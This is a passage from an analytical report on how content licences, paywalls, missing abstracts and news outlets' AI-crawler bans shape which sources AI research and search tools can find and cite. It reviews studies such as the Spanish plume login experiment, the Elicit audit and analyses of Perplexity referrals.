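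The licences cover retrieval as well as training. Giving credit is easier in retrieval because the system has a record of which documents it used, whereas tracing a trained model's output to particular training texts is still a research problem. Share-alike licences such as Wikipedia's require adaptations to have the same licence, and it is unsettled whether an AI summary counts as an adaptation.

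The text itself carries over less well because the builders cleaned it for training. Langlais's team replaced personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses with realistic invented ones. They also corrected scanning errors with a model that, they note, can rewrite badly damaged passages. Gienapp's team deleted paragraphs that appeared elsewhere in the collection, so a document may lack a passage that its original contains. These changes do little harm in training, but a retrieval-based system could quote words or give a phone number that the cited source never contained.

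The collections also go out of date. Kandpal's team gathered most of the Common Pile in late 2024, and the German Commons stops at August 2025. A developer would do better to use them as lists of sources with known licences and fetch current copies from those sources.

### Transcripts

Some evidence exists only as speech, or appears there first. The rights are often complicated, since one recording can involve a producer, several speakers and a company that sells the transcript. The table gives the usual position, which varies by country and contract.

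| Material | Who usually holds the rights | What is free | What a system can cite instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | The uploader, plus owners of any borrowed material | Watching; copying only if the video is openly licensed | The speaker's article, paper or slides |
| Podcasts | The producer, and sometimes guests for their own words | Listening; some shows post transcripts | Episode notes or the guest's published work |
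| Broadcasts | The broadcaster and program makers | Some clips and transcripts on broadcasters' sites | The broadcaster's written story |
| Court hearings | Often nobody, for a verbatim US transcript | US Supreme Court audio and transcripts; many other courts charge | The judgment or written filings |
| Parliamentary hearings | The parliament or state, often with an open license or no copyright | Official transcripts, such as the UK's Hansard | Committee reports or minutes |
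| Company earnings calls | The company for its recording; transcript sellers restrict copying by contract | Usually a webcast, often for a limited time | The earnings release and regulatory filings |

Online video is the largest source of openly licensed speech, but its licences are unreliable. YouTube lets uploaders choose CC BY, and Langlais's team collected transcripts of 2.06 million videos with that label. Kandpal's team considered licence laundering on YouTube "rampant", so they chose more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos with the speech recognition model Whisper. Nearly three quarters of the web text in the German Commons comes from the unchecked set collected by Langlais's team. Some of those transcripts are machine translations, so much of the collection's recent German may not be the words of German speakers.

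YouTube's terms restrict automated copying, even of videos that the uploader has openly licensed. Google owns YouTube, and its Gemini models can process a video directly from a link. Google's systems may therefore have access to a video that a competitor's systems can't access.

Parliaments are the easiest to cover. The Common Pile includes House of Commons debates from 1918 onward and transcripts of US congressional hearings, and the German Commons includes Bundestag debates. Coverage of local government is much patchier. Many councils publish only a video and brief minutes, which record decisions but not the arguments for them. If a trader had told Alder Street's council that her sales had halved, the minutes might record only that members of the public spoke.

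Court transcripts are often harder to get than judgments. In US federal trial courts, a transcript normally goes online 90 days after the court reporter files it, and readers pay by the page. The Common Pile, by contrast, has millions of judgments. But a judgment gives the judge's account of the testimony, so it is a poor substitute for a transcript when checking what a witness said.

Earnings calls have a similar problem. In *Swatch v. Bloomberg* (2014), the federal appeals court in New York held that Bloomberg's distribution of a recorded call to its subscribers was fair use. The ruling helps news services but does not override a contract with a company that sells transcripts. Annual reports are an extensive written alternative. Common Corpus includes US companies' reports from 1993 to 2024, which it treats as public domain even though the companies wrote them. These reports give the financial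 results but leave out analysts' questions and executives' unscripted answers.

Podcasts and broadcasts may have no written version. A developer with permission can transcribe the recording, but speech recognition makes mistakes, especially with names and numbers. An AI system's answer should therefore cite the recording with a time stamp so readers can hear the original words.

There is little evidence on how often AI answers cite speech. Search-marketing firms count links to YouTube in AI answers, and several rank it among the most-cited sites, but a link doesn't show whether the system used the transcript or only the video's title and description. No published measurement appears to separate the two, and none appears to exist for podcasts, broadcasts, hearings or earnings calls.

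An auditor can fill part of this gap by collecting 100 answers that cite videos and checking whether each cited claim appears in the video's title, description or speech. If nearly all the claims appear in titles or descriptions, the system is probably not using the transcripts, even if it cites videos often.

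## Measuring which scientific papers are missed

An audit requires a list of the papers in the system's corpus, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system. They can instead ask the system to search for papers on a subject whose literature someone has already collected in full, and count how many of those papers it finds.

Published systematic reviews are a good source of lists of papers that an AI system should find, because they draw on searches of several databases and name every included study. The tester gives the system the review's question, blocks its access to the review, and matches its results to the list by DOI. Sensitivity is the share of listed papers that the system finds, and precision is the share of its results that are on the list. For each listed paper, the tester also records the publisher, the year, whether a free copy exists, and, if the paper was missed, the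 step at which the system failed.

A low score may result from poor searching rather than restricted access. To check whether access is the problem, the tester runs a paired access test, repeating the search with access to restricted sources and everything else unchanged.

### The library-login experiment

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, ran this test on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led a 2025 review that collected 102 articles published between 1968 and 2023 that contained the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Four are about the plume, 14 rely on it in their argument, and 84 mention it in passing.

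In July and August 2026 the team gave five AI tools the same prompt. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of the articles, ChatGPT Deep Research 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Anthropic's Claude Code 15 and Claude's web interface 7. Together they found 57. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so it may have found more than 16. The team did not control which tools had a browser already logged in somewhere, so these scores can't be used to rank the models.

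The paired test was better controlled. It used Codex and Claude Code, coding agents that run on the user's computer and can operate a browser. Each searched twice with the same prompt, once with the browser's cookies cleared and once after Al Kalbani had signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. The counts by period below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Articles on the list | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
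|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| Wiley journals (62) | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Other publishers (40) | 21 | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| Before 2000 (18) | 5 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| 2000–2019 (57) | 21 | 49 | 5 | 47 |
| 2020 onward (27) | 16 | 20 | 9 | 25 |

Without the login, Codex found nearly three times as many articles as Claude Code, but with it the two found almost the same number. Anyone who saw only the first run would have concluded that Codex was much better at searching.

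Wiley's journals account for 32 of the 40 articles that Codex gained and 41 of the 64 that Claude Code gained. But counting by publisher can hide differences between journals. In the earlier comparison, the five tools together found all six articles from the *International Journal of Climatology* but only 13 of 35 from the magazine *Weather*, and Wiley publishes both. A tester with enough papers should also count by journal.

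Poe and Dryer argued in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2026 that AI-written reviews cite a few classics and a lot of very recent work but skip the decades between because of paywalls. The figures by period don't show that dip for either agent. Without the login, both did worst on the oldest articles and best on the newest. However, the list has only four articles from before 1995, which is too few to show how the agents treat classics.

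### Four barriers and how to separate them

Agents can miss articles for reasons other than paywalls. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free to read after a year, so all 11 of its articles on the list were free by the time of the test. Codex found eight of them without a login, but Claude Code found none because the society's website blocked its automated requests. Google Scholar also interrupted both agents, in Codex's case with a CAPTCHA.

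Indexes can also miss relevant articles. Web of Science requires a subscription, and even subscribers can search only titles, abstracts and keywords. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full text. Buying access to Web of Science would therefore do little to help an agent find an article that mentions the term only in its body text.

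The last barrier is that Wiley's website shows *Weather* articles from before about 2005 as scanned page images, and a search can't match a phrase inside an image. The five tools found only two of the 11 *Weather* articles from those years, compared with seven of 11 from other journals. All the PDFs the team collected had searchable text, so an agent that could download them could have avoided this problem.

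Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that logging in gave the agents access to the university's subscriptions and also let them into websites that had blocked them. The increase from 15 to 79 therefore doesn't measure the effect of paywalls alone.

A third run could separate the effect of the subscription from the effect of passing CAPTCHAs. The agent would use a browser with no subscriptions, in which a person had already passed any CAPTCHAs. Testers who can't arrange that can split the gains by whether each article has a free copy. The subscription can't explain gains among free articles, but it explains most of the others.

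The experiment probably overstates how much access helps with an ordinary question. The agents had to find every article containing a phrase, and 84 of the 102 articles only mention it in passing, so finding most of them depended on full text. Someone researching what causes the plume would want the other 18, which are more likely to name it in the title or abstract. The experiment also covered only one narrow topic in one field, a third of the articles came from a single magazine, and each agent ran once per condition. Chance could shift these counts by several articles, but it is unlikely to explain gains of 40 and 64.

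### When the search is at fault

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, found a similar shortfall that had much less to do with access. They tested Elicit Pro, a paid research assistant that searches the Semantic Scholar database, against four health research reviews. The reviews covered the harms of vaping, the cost-effectiveness of physical activity programs, drugs used in fertility treatment, and breast reconstruction. Elicit picks the 500 papers whose titles and abstracts best match a question, then screens them against the review's criteria.

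Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the reviews' own searches. Its precision was much higher, at 41.8% against 7.6%, so its users would have read far fewer irrelevant papers. The 94.5% somewhat overstates the sensitivity of the reviews' own searches, because the list of eligible studies left out any that both methods missed. The list consisted of the studies those searches had found plus 11 that only Elicit found.

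The paper contains little about how much of the gap comes from access, but its counts allow an estimate. Elicit missed 125 eligible studies across the four reviews.

| What happened to the study | Number | Could access explain the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Semantic Scholar | 15 | Yes, though an index can have gaps for other reasons |
| In Semantic Scholar, not open access | 25 | Perhaps, if the abstract was missing |
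| In Semantic Scholar and open access | 51 | Hardly |
| Retrieved, then rejected in screening | 34 | Sometimes, if the full text would have settled a doubt |

Elicit found 81 of the 206 eligible studies, or 39%. Adding the 15 missing from its database would raise that to 47%, and also adding the 25 closed ones would raise it to 59%. The studies lost in screening are harder to classify, because Elicit rejected some when it could not determine the participants' ages or whether the setting was British, which the full text might have made clear. Even if lack of access explained every loss except the 51 open-access studies, full access would have raised the share only to 75%. These figures support Lau and Golder's view that Elicit's searching was more to blame than its access.

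Missing full text may also not matter. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a scoping review, used Elicit to look for studies of young people. Elicit had no full text for ten of its 20 candidates. A reviewer ruled out four of the ten from their titles and abstracts and obtained the full text of the other six, none of which met all the criteria. Ten papers are too few to generalize from, but the check takes little work, and anyone who relies on such a tool could repeat it.

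The Spanish plume and Elicit results are compatible because the tasks differ. Finding a phrase in the body of an article requires the full text, but finding studies on a topic requires mainly titles and abstracts, which most publishers show to everyone. Whether full text leads to better conclusions once a paper has been found is a separate question.

Lau and Golder ran their searches in February and March 2025, and Elicit has changed since. Other evaluations have a similar lag. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of published evaluations and found that the median one tested a model weaker than the best available at the time. Newer models will probably recover many of the 51 open-access studies, but they can't find papers that the database has never held, so access should account for a growing share of the studies they still miss.

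### Abstracts missing from open indexes

A search by title and abstract works only if the index has the abstract. Webster (2026) points out in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata* that AI tools for finding papers rely heavily on a few open sources, including OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. Some large publishers have been withdrawing abstracts from these sources.

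OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's closed articles in November 2022 and of Elsevier's in November 2024. Kramer (2024), in *More open abstracts?*, estimated that the second removal would remove about 1.1 million abstracts of recent articles and up to 11.5 million across all years. Before that, OpenAlex had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent articles. By September 2025, the figure for articles from 2022 to 2024 was as low as 22.5%, according to Library Learning Space's (2025) summary of an article by the librarian Aaron Tay. Publishers can now sell abstracts to AI companies, which gives them a reason to withhold them.

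Many of the missing abstracts were never in the open sources. Publishers can deposit abstracts with Crossref, but *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, cites research showing that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited none in 2023 and 2024. Even before the Elsevier removal, the subscription indexes included abstracts more often. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) found that, among articles in all three databases, 87% had abstracts in OpenAlex and over 92% had them in the other two.

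A search can miss a paper if the index has lost its abstract. Suppose the journal version of the Alder Street study is called "Two years on: evidence from a mid-sized city". Its abstract mentions card spending and a street closure, but its title mentions neither. Without the abstract, a question about shops on a closed street would match nothing in the paper's index entry, and the system would probably never find the paper.

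Biomedicine has largely escaped the problem of missing abstracts. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) checked 4,000 biomedical papers in four databases. Crossref had no abstracts for the 360 Elsevier papers. OpenAlex lacked abstracts for only 23 of the 4,000, so it must have had them for at least 337 of the Elsevier papers, or 94%. This is probably because OpenAlex collects abstracts from PubMed, among other sources, and PubMed had them for 99% of the sample. Coverage is probably worse in fields without a similar public index, such as chemistry and engineering, so a developer shouldn't apply an overall coverage figure to a particular field.

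Some abstracts are missing for reasons other than rights. Editorials and letters often have none. OpenAlex disclosed in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that about 3 million abstracts from 2024 to 2026 had never reached users because of a technical fault, which it has since fixed. Tay's figure for Elsevier predates that repair, so the fault may account for part of the drop he found.

Testers can measure the effect of missing abstracts by checking which papers on their list have an abstract in the system's index, then comparing the system's sensitivity for papers with and without one. Testers who subscribe to another index can also look for the missing abstracts there. Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, needed abstracts to match patents with papers, and used Scopus, Elsevier's subscription database, to look up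 those missing from OpenAlex.

### The open-access share of AI references

Another approach is to look at what AI models cite. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked whether each reference existed. Among the references he could verify, between 77.3% and 91.8% were open access, depending on the model. He puts the share for all published research at 50 to 55%. He counts a paper as open access if OpenAlex lists a free copy, whatever its license.

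The models had no search tool, so when Naser asked for papers on a topic, they wrote references from memory of their training. No paywall or crawler block could have stopped them at that moment. The result could reflect which papers were available for training, but we can infer little from it about whether paywalls determine what AI systems cite when they look papers up.

Some of the references may not have come from memory either. In one part of the study, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and asked them to choose five, and his open-access figures seem to include these answers. He counted 42% of all references as fabricated, but the fabrication rates for the two kinds of memory prompt were 74% and 55%, so the total must include other references with a lower rate. If those were picked from the lists, the open-access share partly reflects which papers Naser chose to list.

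The fame of the cited papers is a bigger complication. The memory prompts asked for the "most important and influential" papers or for the most significant recent advances. The median verified reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, whereas the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Well-known papers are more likely to have a free copy somewhere, so a list of them would contain an unusually high share of freely available papers even if its compiler had access to every paper.

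The age and field of the requested papers also tend to raise the open-access share above the 50 to 55% base, which covers all ages and fields. Half of the memory prompts asked for work from 2020 to 2025, and recent papers are more often open access than older ones. A quarter of the topics were in AI, where researchers routinely post free preprints.

Verification may add to the skew. Naser could count only references that closely matched a real paper, and more than half of the references he rejected were near matches that probably referred to real papers. If models reproduce references to closed papers less accurately, the count will miss more of those papers.

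A fairer comparison would pair each verified reference with other papers from the same field and year that have a similar number of citations, and check how many of those are open access. But if being free to read helps a paper gain citations, matching on citations hides part of the advantage the tester wants to measure.

Researchers have argued about that advantage for more than 20 years. In a 2002 letter to *The Lancet*, Reinhard Wentz used the term FUTON bias, from "full text on the net", for the habit of concentrating on papers available in full online and neglecting the rest. Others described a similar preference for papers whose abstracts are online. In 2010, Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues disputed the word "bias", arguing that free access lets researchers use good papers they would otherwise have missed but doesn't get weak ones cited.

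Human bibliographies are also skewed towards free papers, and models learn from text that humans wrote, so some of the skew in Naser's figures may come from that text. To show that an AI system adds to the skew, a tester would need to compare its references with those that researchers chose for the same question. Comparing them with the published literature as a whole wouldn't show this, because human bibliographies don't match it either.

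## Measuring which news outlets withdraw and what is cited instead

Nobody keeps lists of the news stories on a question, as systematic reviews do for papers, so researchers who study missing news mostly count outlets instead of articles. They use scores from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent organization that reviews news sites. Its factual rating runs from 0 to 10, with lower scores for more reliable outlets. Its slant rating runs from −10 for the extreme left to +10 for the extreme right. With these scores, a tester can count the outlets that block AI systems, calculate how the pool of accessible outlets changes without them, and see where the systems send their users.

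### Counting who blocks

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used MBFC's labels to pick 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, then checked each site's robots.txt file for rules blocking any of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a working file, 60.0% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. About a quarter of the misinformation sites had no working file, which crawlers may treat as permission. Among all sites that were online, the figures were 57.8% and 6.7%.

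The share of reputable sites that barred an AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, to half by January 2024. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025. Popularity probably explains some of the difference, since bigger sites have more staff to manage access. The team could inspect 14 misinformation sites that rank among the world's 10,000 most visited, and four of them (29%) barred an AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites overall, though 14 is a small sample.

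A robots.txt count also misses sites that block crawlers by refusing their requests. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. When they used the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. When they used the older name Anthropic-AI, 18.0% and 10.2% refused, respectively. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both crawler names, only one had matching rules in its robots.txt. Some sites may have refused because they recognized the requests as fakes. Even so, the real difference in access is probably smaller than the 60-to-9 comparison suggests.

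*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers only GPTBot for September 2025. Of 3,668 outlets that MBFC had rated, 34.2% blocked it. The share was 55.4% among outlets with high factual ratings, 8.4% among those with mixed ratings and 3.7% among those with low ratings. It was 58.0% among neutral outlets, 19.6% among left-leaning ones and 4.1% among right-leaning ones.

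The difference between left and right depends on how one measures slant. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. On this scale, 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, while the rates for sites with strongly left and strongly right audiences were almost identical, at 7.3% and 7.0%. This sample includes many sites that aren't news outlets, so it doesn't refute the result from the MBFC ratings. In both samples, sites near the center block most, but only the MBFC ratings show right-leaning sites blocking less than left-leaning ones.

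Both teams relied on MBFC and counted each outlet once, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Newspaper chains often set one policy for all their titles. In the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, the three sites with the longest blocklists (54 crawlers each) all belong to one company, WEHCO Media. Counting by owner as well as by outlet would show how many separate decisions a percentage reflects.

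### Why a training ban is not a citation ban

A site can block crawlers that collect training data and still allow AI search, so a figure such as "60% block at least one AI crawler" overstates how many sites are closed to AI search. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped outlets by factual rating and by slant, and found that fewer outlets in every group blocked ChatGPT-User than GPTBot.

*AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by the news industry standards body IPTC, breaks down the bans by crawler for 504 publishers. About half of the publishers block no AI crawlers.

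| Company | Training crawler | Search-index crawler | User-request crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38.1% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Anthropic | 37.5% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Perplexity | None tracked | 29.7% | 18.7% |

Nearly twice as many publishers block GPTBot as block OAI-SearchBot, so the GPTBot figure overstates how many are missing from ChatGPT's search index. The gap is smaller among top news sites, where Search Engine Journal reported that 62% blocked GPTBot, 49% blocked OAI-SearchBot and 40% blocked ChatGPT-User.

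Training bans also exaggerate the gap between high- and low-quality outlets. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, compared training and search bans by the same publisher against the same AI company, across 9,611 news and media publishers. Training bans were 18 percentage points more common than search bans among highly factual outlets, but only 4 points more common among the least factual. The gap between the two groups is therefore 14 points wider for training bans than for search bans. Zhu also found that search bans began to catch up after July 2024, when the protection service Cloudflare gave sites a button that blocks AI crawlers as a class, so some outlets may now block search crawlers only because the button includes them.

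Highly rated outlets still withdraw more often than others when the count includes only bans on search and user crawlers. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) tracked these bans at 8,082 outlets, leaving out crawlers used only for training, such as GPTBot. By December 2025, 2,613 outlets had at some point banned one of ChatGPT's search or user crawlers, and 2,331 had banned one of Perplexity's. Only 484 had banned Claude's and 271 had banned Grok's. Outlets in the top group for factual rating accounted for at least 85% of the bans against each platform, though they made up 54.5% of the sample. This implies that roughly half of the highly rated outlets had banned a ChatGPT search or user crawler, compared with at most about one in nine of the others.

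Google-Extended is harder to classify because this robots.txt entry covers training and the Gemini app but not AI Overviews. Zhou and colleagues count it as an access ban. They find 2,871 bans on Gemini when they include it and 412 when they don't. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Meng Liu (2026) examined AI Overviews on results pages where a site ranked in the top ten. The overviews cited sites that block Google-Extended 40% of the time and sites that block no AI crawler 47% of the time. The two groups appear for different searches and at different ranks, so the seven-point difference isn't an effect of the block.

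Since 31 August 2026, every site has been able to use a separate Google setting to opt out of AI Overviews, which Google says doesn't affect a site's place in ordinary search. Liu looked for sites that had opted out among about 22,000 that already blocked an AI crawler. A week after the setting opened, overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 such sites with enough records to check. By mid-November, the share of sites that went uncited had not risen. Only site owners can see the setting, so Liu had to infer its use from citations, but this method can detect a departure. The search consultancy Zyppy, for example, announced that it had opted out in September. Overviews had cited it on six of ten pages where it ranked just before that, and on none of seven while it was out.

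Eleven weeks is a short time, and publishers may be waiting to see what others do. So far, outlets that refuse training have mostly stayed in AI Overviews. The sections below cover standalone assistants such as Perplexity, which many good outlets have banned from accessing their content.

### Calculating what remains

The effect of an outlet's exit depends on its size and on which outlets remain. Suppose a pool has three outlets. Outlet A has 50% of the traffic and a factual rating of 1, B has 30% and a rating of 2, and C has 20% and a rating of 7. The average rating, weighted by traffic, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.5. The concentration index (HHI) is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800.

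If A bans the system, B and C split the pool in their old proportions, so their shares become 60% and 40%. The average rating worsens to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.0, and the HHI becomes 60² + 40² = 5,200. The table also shows the results if B or C leaves instead.

| Pool | Average factual rating (lower is better) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All three outlets | 2.5 | 3,800 |
| A leaves | 4.0 | 5,200 |
| B leaves | 2.7 | 5,918 |
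| C leaves | 1.4 | 5,313 |

The HHI can rise even when the pool loses its worst-rated outlet, so it has to be read alongside the ratings. In a large pool, it can also fall when an outlet leaves. If H is the HHI divided by 10,000, an exit raises the index only when the departing outlet's share is below 2H/(1 + H). For a pool with an HHI of 60, which is about the level for news sites in ordinary search, that cutoff is 1.2% of traffic, so a ban by one giant site would make the pool look more diverse.

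Zhou and colleagues did this calculation every month for each of five AI platforms. They weighted outlets by their traffic from ordinary search in 2022, before the bans began. Because the weights are fixed, the results change only when outlets ban or unban a platform, not when the platform changes its ranking or its users' interests change.

The average factual rating worsened for the pools of outlets open to ChatGPT and Perplexity, and both pools shifted to the right, ChatGPT's more than Perplexity's. Gemini's pool became more concentrated but kept about the same factual rating and slant. Claude's pool worsened slightly from April 2025, and Grok's barely changed because few outlets had banned Grok.

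These changes are small in absolute terms. On the paper's chart of factual ratings, all the pools score roughly between 2.5 and 2.9 on the ten-point scale, and MBFC calls anything from 2.0 to 4.5 "mostly factual". However, a small change in the average can occur alongside a serious loss on a particular subject. If a town's only newspaper bans a system, the national average hardly changes, but the system may have nothing left to cite about that town.

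The calculation also removes every outlet with a robots.txt ban and treats all others as fully open. A paywalled newspaper without a ban stays in the pool, although the system can read little of it. An outlet with a ban drops out even if the system gets its articles another way, such as through a licensing deal. A developer who knows what the system can open should use that information instead of robots.txt.

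### Where AI systems send readers

A worse pool does not necessarily produce worse answers, because the system selects what to use from it. Zhou and colleagues examined those selections through referrals, the visits that outlets receive from links in AI answers. They combined the MBFC ratings and the ban records with monthly visit estimates from the marketing-data firm Semrush for January 2022 to December 2025. The next table gives their results for 2025, this time weighting outlets by referrals.

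| Source of visits | Factual rating (lower is better) | HHI | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 2.50 | 57 | −0.43 |
| All five AI platforms, range | 1.68 to 2.18 | 166 to 475 | −0.72 to −0.41 |

On average, every AI platform sent users to more factual outlets than ordinary search did. This is evidence against the simplest worry about bans, that good outlets leave and AI systems fall back on bad ones. Perplexity had one of the largest numbers of bans and also the best factual rating of the five.

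A weakness of the comparison is that AI platforms and search engines sent people to different kinds of site. Academic journals, which MBFC also rates, received 10 to 16% of AI referrals but only 1.7% of visits from search. Newspapers received 6 to 13% of AI referrals, compared with 23.6% of visits from search. People probably take different questions to an assistant, and many use a search engine to reach a site they already have in mind. Comparing newspapers only with newspapers would remove part of this difference. The comparison with search also can't show what the bans did, because it doesn't show how factual the AI referrals would have been without them. They might have been even more factual.

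AI referrals were much more concentrated than visits from search. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equally sized outlets that would produce the same concentration. That number is about 175 for search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity. Bans explain little of Perplexity's concentration. Between its first months and the end of 2025, the HHI of its referrals rose from about 260 to about 590, while the HHI of the outlets it could access rose only modestly. Most of the increase must come from how Perplexity ranks sources or from what its users ask and click.

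Referrals are also an imprecise measure of citations, because most people never click. Liu mentions clickstream research in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. In an experiment described on ProMarket, links inside AI Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. An outlet whose findings fit into one sentence may get many citations and few visits. The reverse can happen with an outlet that readers visit for photographs or a long interview.

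### What happened when outlets banned Perplexity

The same study provides the best evidence that a ban has an effect. Outlets banned Perplexity in different months, from January 2024 onward. Using a staggered difference-in-differences design, Zhou and colleagues compared the change in an outlet's referrals after its ban with the change over the same months at outlets without a ban. This gives a fair estimate if referrals to the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the bans.

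The comparison covered 7,736 outlets over 37 months, 2,309 of which banned Perplexity at some point. In the year before a ban, referrals to the outlets about to impose it followed the same trend as referrals to the others. After the ban, referrals to the outlets that imposed it fell by 46 to 48%, depending on which of three estimation methods was used. The simplest method can go wrong because it compares outlets that ban Perplexity later with outlets that have already banned it. The other two avoid this and gave almost the same estimate.

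The timing of some bans makes the causal interpretation more believable. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 26 reputable sites switched from partly to fully blocking Perplexity's crawler in July 2024, a month after press reports that it was ignoring robots.txt. Those sites were presumably reacting to the reports rather than to a change in their own traffic.

Still, an outlet that adds a ban may also install active blocking or tighten its paywall in the same month, and the data can't separate these effects. The percentage is also less certain than the narrow range implies. The researchers analyzed the logarithm of one plus the number of visits so they could include months with none. When many months have zero visits, the result depends partly on the unit used to count visits. The paper's charts of Perplexity's referrals leave out months when 200 or fewer outlets received any, so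 zeros were evidently common early on.

Visits that move from a banning outlet to one in the comparison group could also exaggerate the fall. But when the researchers took account of bans by similar outlets, the estimated fall grew to between 54 and 57%. An outlet that bans Perplexity therefore seems to lose a large part of its referrals, probably around half.

The causal result covers only Perplexity. Semrush has no ChatGPT figures from October 2023 to April 2024, when many outlets were adding bans, and few outlets had banned Claude or Grok.

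### Where the displaced visits went

To test whether bans shift Perplexity's referrals to similar outlets, Zhou and colleagues grouped outlets by size, factual rating and slant. For each outlet, they calculated what share of its group, measured by traffic, had banned Perplexity, then checked whether the outlet's own referrals rose as that share increased.

Outlets gained referrals when similar outlets banned Perplexity, most clearly when the outlets were similar in size. When another 10% of an outlet's size group banned Perplexity, the outlet's referrals rose by about 52%. The increase was 17% for the group with a similar factual rating and 4% for the group with a similar slant. The next table breaks these averages down, with percentages calculated from the paper's coefficients.

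| Group | Change in an outlet's referrals when another 10% of its group bans Perplexity |
|---|---|
| **Size** | |
| Largest fifth | +101% |
| Second-largest fifth | +38% |
| Middle fifth | +13% |
| Second-smallest fifth | +1% |
| Smallest fifth | −14% |
| **Factual rating** | |
| High or very high | +8% |
| Mostly factual | +16% |
| Mixed | +9% |
| Low or very low | −5% |
| **Slant** | |
| Least biased | +4% |
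| Left-center | +3% |
| Right-center | −1% |
| Far left | −3% |
| Far right | −5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that displaced visits go to the largest and most reliable outlets that remain accessible. The table fits their claim about size, but their claim about reliability holds only loosely. Perplexity seems to avoid the least reliable outlets without strongly preferring the most reliable ones. Outlets with low ratings gained nothing when similar outlets left, but the top-rated group gained less than the "mostly factual" group and about as much as outlets with mixed ratings.

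The researchers checked the result by shuffling the labels for size, factual rating and slant among outlets 100 times. The shuffled data gave effects centered on zero. The real estimates for size and factual rating lay far outside the range of the shuffled effects, and the estimate for slant was borderline.

The size estimates are nevertheless too large to take literally. If outlets with 10% of a group's traffic ban Perplexity and lose 48% of their referrals, about 4.8% of the group's referrals become available to other outlets. Even if all of those went to the remaining outlets in the group, their total would rise by only about 5%, yet the table shows referrals to the largest outlets doubling. This may be partly because the analysis gives every outlet equal weight, so a jump from ten visits to 40 at a minor site counts as much as a fourfold jump at a major one.

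Perplexity's growth is a more likely explanation for much of the measured effect. As the service gained users throughout the period, large outlets probably gained more visits than small ones, many of which stayed at or near zero. Large outlets were also the ones adding bans. The analysis removes the average growth across all outlets but not the faster growth among large ones, so some of the effect attributed to bans may come from Perplexity's expansion. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem, because random groups all grow at the same pace. The direction of the result is plausible, but a developer shouldn't use these percentages to predict the effect of the next ban.

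### Does a ban keep an outlet out of the answers?

Referrals are not citations, so direct counts of who gets cited are also needed, and these come mostly from marketing companies. In *The New Readers*, Mostafa ElBermawy (2026) counted 31 million citations, recorded between October 2025 and July 2026, on behalf of Goodie, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. The table shows how many times each AI system cited the website of *The New York Times*, even though the newspaper blocks all 13 major AI crawlers on his list.

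| System | Citations of nytimes.com |
|---|---|
| Grok | 37,642 |
| Google AI Overviews | 8,007 |
| Perplexity | 4,303 |
| DeepSeek | 4,214 |
| Google AI Mode | 2,527 |
| Meta AI | 1,755 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 971 |
| Claude | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 |

ElBermawy concludes that blocking works against companies that honor it. The table is consistent with that, but it covers only one newspaper, the *Times*, which is suing OpenAI. OpenAI may have its own reasons to keep the paper out of ChatGPT's answers, whatever robots.txt says. His remark that publishers can't refuse AI Overviews without leaving Google Search is also out of date, because Google opened its opt-out setting to all sites a month after he published. *Revealed*, an analysis by the think tank IPPR, shows the same split between systems for the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies but was a source for 52.5% of Google's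 overviews on news questions.

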